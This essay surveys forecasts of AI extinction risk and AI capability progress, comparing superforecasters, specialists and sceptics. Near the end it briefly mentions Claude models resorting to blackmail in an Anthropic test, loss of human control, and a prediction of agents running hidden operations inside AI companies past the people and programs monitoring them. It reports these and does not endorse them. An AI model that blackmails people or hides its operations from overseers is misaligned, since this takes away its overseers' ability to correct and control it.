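In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Over four months, 169 people made and discussed forecasts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). About half were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The rest were specialists.

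According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. The specialists' figure is rough, with a margin of error from 0.49% to 10%. It is also not directly comparable with the 5% from the researcher survey, because that survey included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline.

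Individual estimates differ even more. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01% and Yudkowsky above 95%. This is partly because people are estimating different things. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later worked for the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% for extinction. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton has given 10–20% after taking other people's views into account, but more than 50% on his own judgement.

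The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes sharp disagreement over loss of control. Its three conditions for loss of control help explain the disagreement, because people who agree that AI will become able to undermine human control may still disagree about whether it will tend to do so or ever have the opportunity.

Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The answers are not independent, because the models were trained on much of the same text, which probably included the survey itself, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Treating the answers as further evidence would therefore count some human opinions twice.

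### How well people predicted AI's abilities

It is too early to check the estimates for 2100, but many forecasts about AI's abilities can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

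| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

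Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but progress on the first two was even faster than he forecast. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasts made only a year ahead by people who followed AI closely look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025; the actual result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking, one of the abilities that matter most for misuse. The forecast there was 20 points too low.

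The biggest surprise was mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about 28 years earlier. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of such a solution by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

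Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to correct for this kind of mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40 hours. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon has since been reported as about a working week, well above her first forecast and well below her second. She may have overcorrected, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since then.

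Longer-range forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged them about right overall. When the article appeared, AI could already write school essays, which they had expected later, but still couldn't fold laundry, which they had expected by then.

People are also too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025) asked readers questions about AI in 2027, such as how well it would do in a programming contest, and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. The ranges were so narrow and overlapped so little that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

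### Claims from 2022 and 2023

Some sceptical claims failed quickly. In January 2022 LeCun said that no amount of text would teach a language model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions a little over a year later. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a month before DALL-E 2 came out. His complaint that the models were unreliable has held up better, as Epoch AI's tests of office work show.

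The people most worried about AI have done better at predicting its abilities, but not always by much. In early 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano compared forecasts of whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky was closer, but both had thought it unlikely.

Their broader warnings are harder to score. Bengio estimated in 2023 that human-level AI was five to 20 years away, which can't be proved too early until 2043. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, according to the collection *2025 in AI predictions*. It is hard to imagine an event that would prove this wrong. The fear that fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections can be checked, and it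 did not come true.

### Does a good record carry over to catastrophe?

Forecasters improve by finding out when they are wrong. They can get this feedback within months on forecasts about benchmarks, but have never had it on forecasts about extinction. Even a long wait without a catastrophe would teach us little about whose forecast was better. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance in each decade and another gives it 10%, the first expects a century without one with 90% probability and the second with 35%. Such a century would therefore favour the first forecast by only 2.6 to 1.

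AI systems don't get around this problem. They have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but the test can only use questions whose answers eventually become known.

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on much more than how capable AI becomes. For example, a superforecaster could reach 0.38% by giving very capable AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it does (both inputs are invented). If recent progress makes its arrival certain, the estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still only a quarter of the AI specialists' 3%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what capable AI would do and how well people would respond. Faster progress might also raise the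 chance that such AI causes extinction, by leaving less time to fix problems, but we can't work out how much from benchmark scores.

Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the models' abilities but were right to expect little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Even a correct forecast of every test score would not have been enough to predict the economic effects.

People can also act on a warning and prevent the predicted harm, which can make it hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was useful or a false alarm. In June 2025 it would have been reasonable to expect the next Claude models to resort to blackmail in Anthropic's test, but the company changed its training and the behavior stopped.

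For the same reasons, a sceptic's mistakes about what AI can do don't show that catastrophe is likely. LeCun's error about tables is a reason to distrust his predictions of what language models can't learn, but it has little bearing on whether people will keep a dangerous system contained.

Forecasts about the steps between ability and catastrophe would be more informative, and a few can soon be checked. One is Cotra's prediction about agents running hidden operations inside AI companies. Its outcome depends on the agents' ability and on whether they get past the people and programs watching for such operations.
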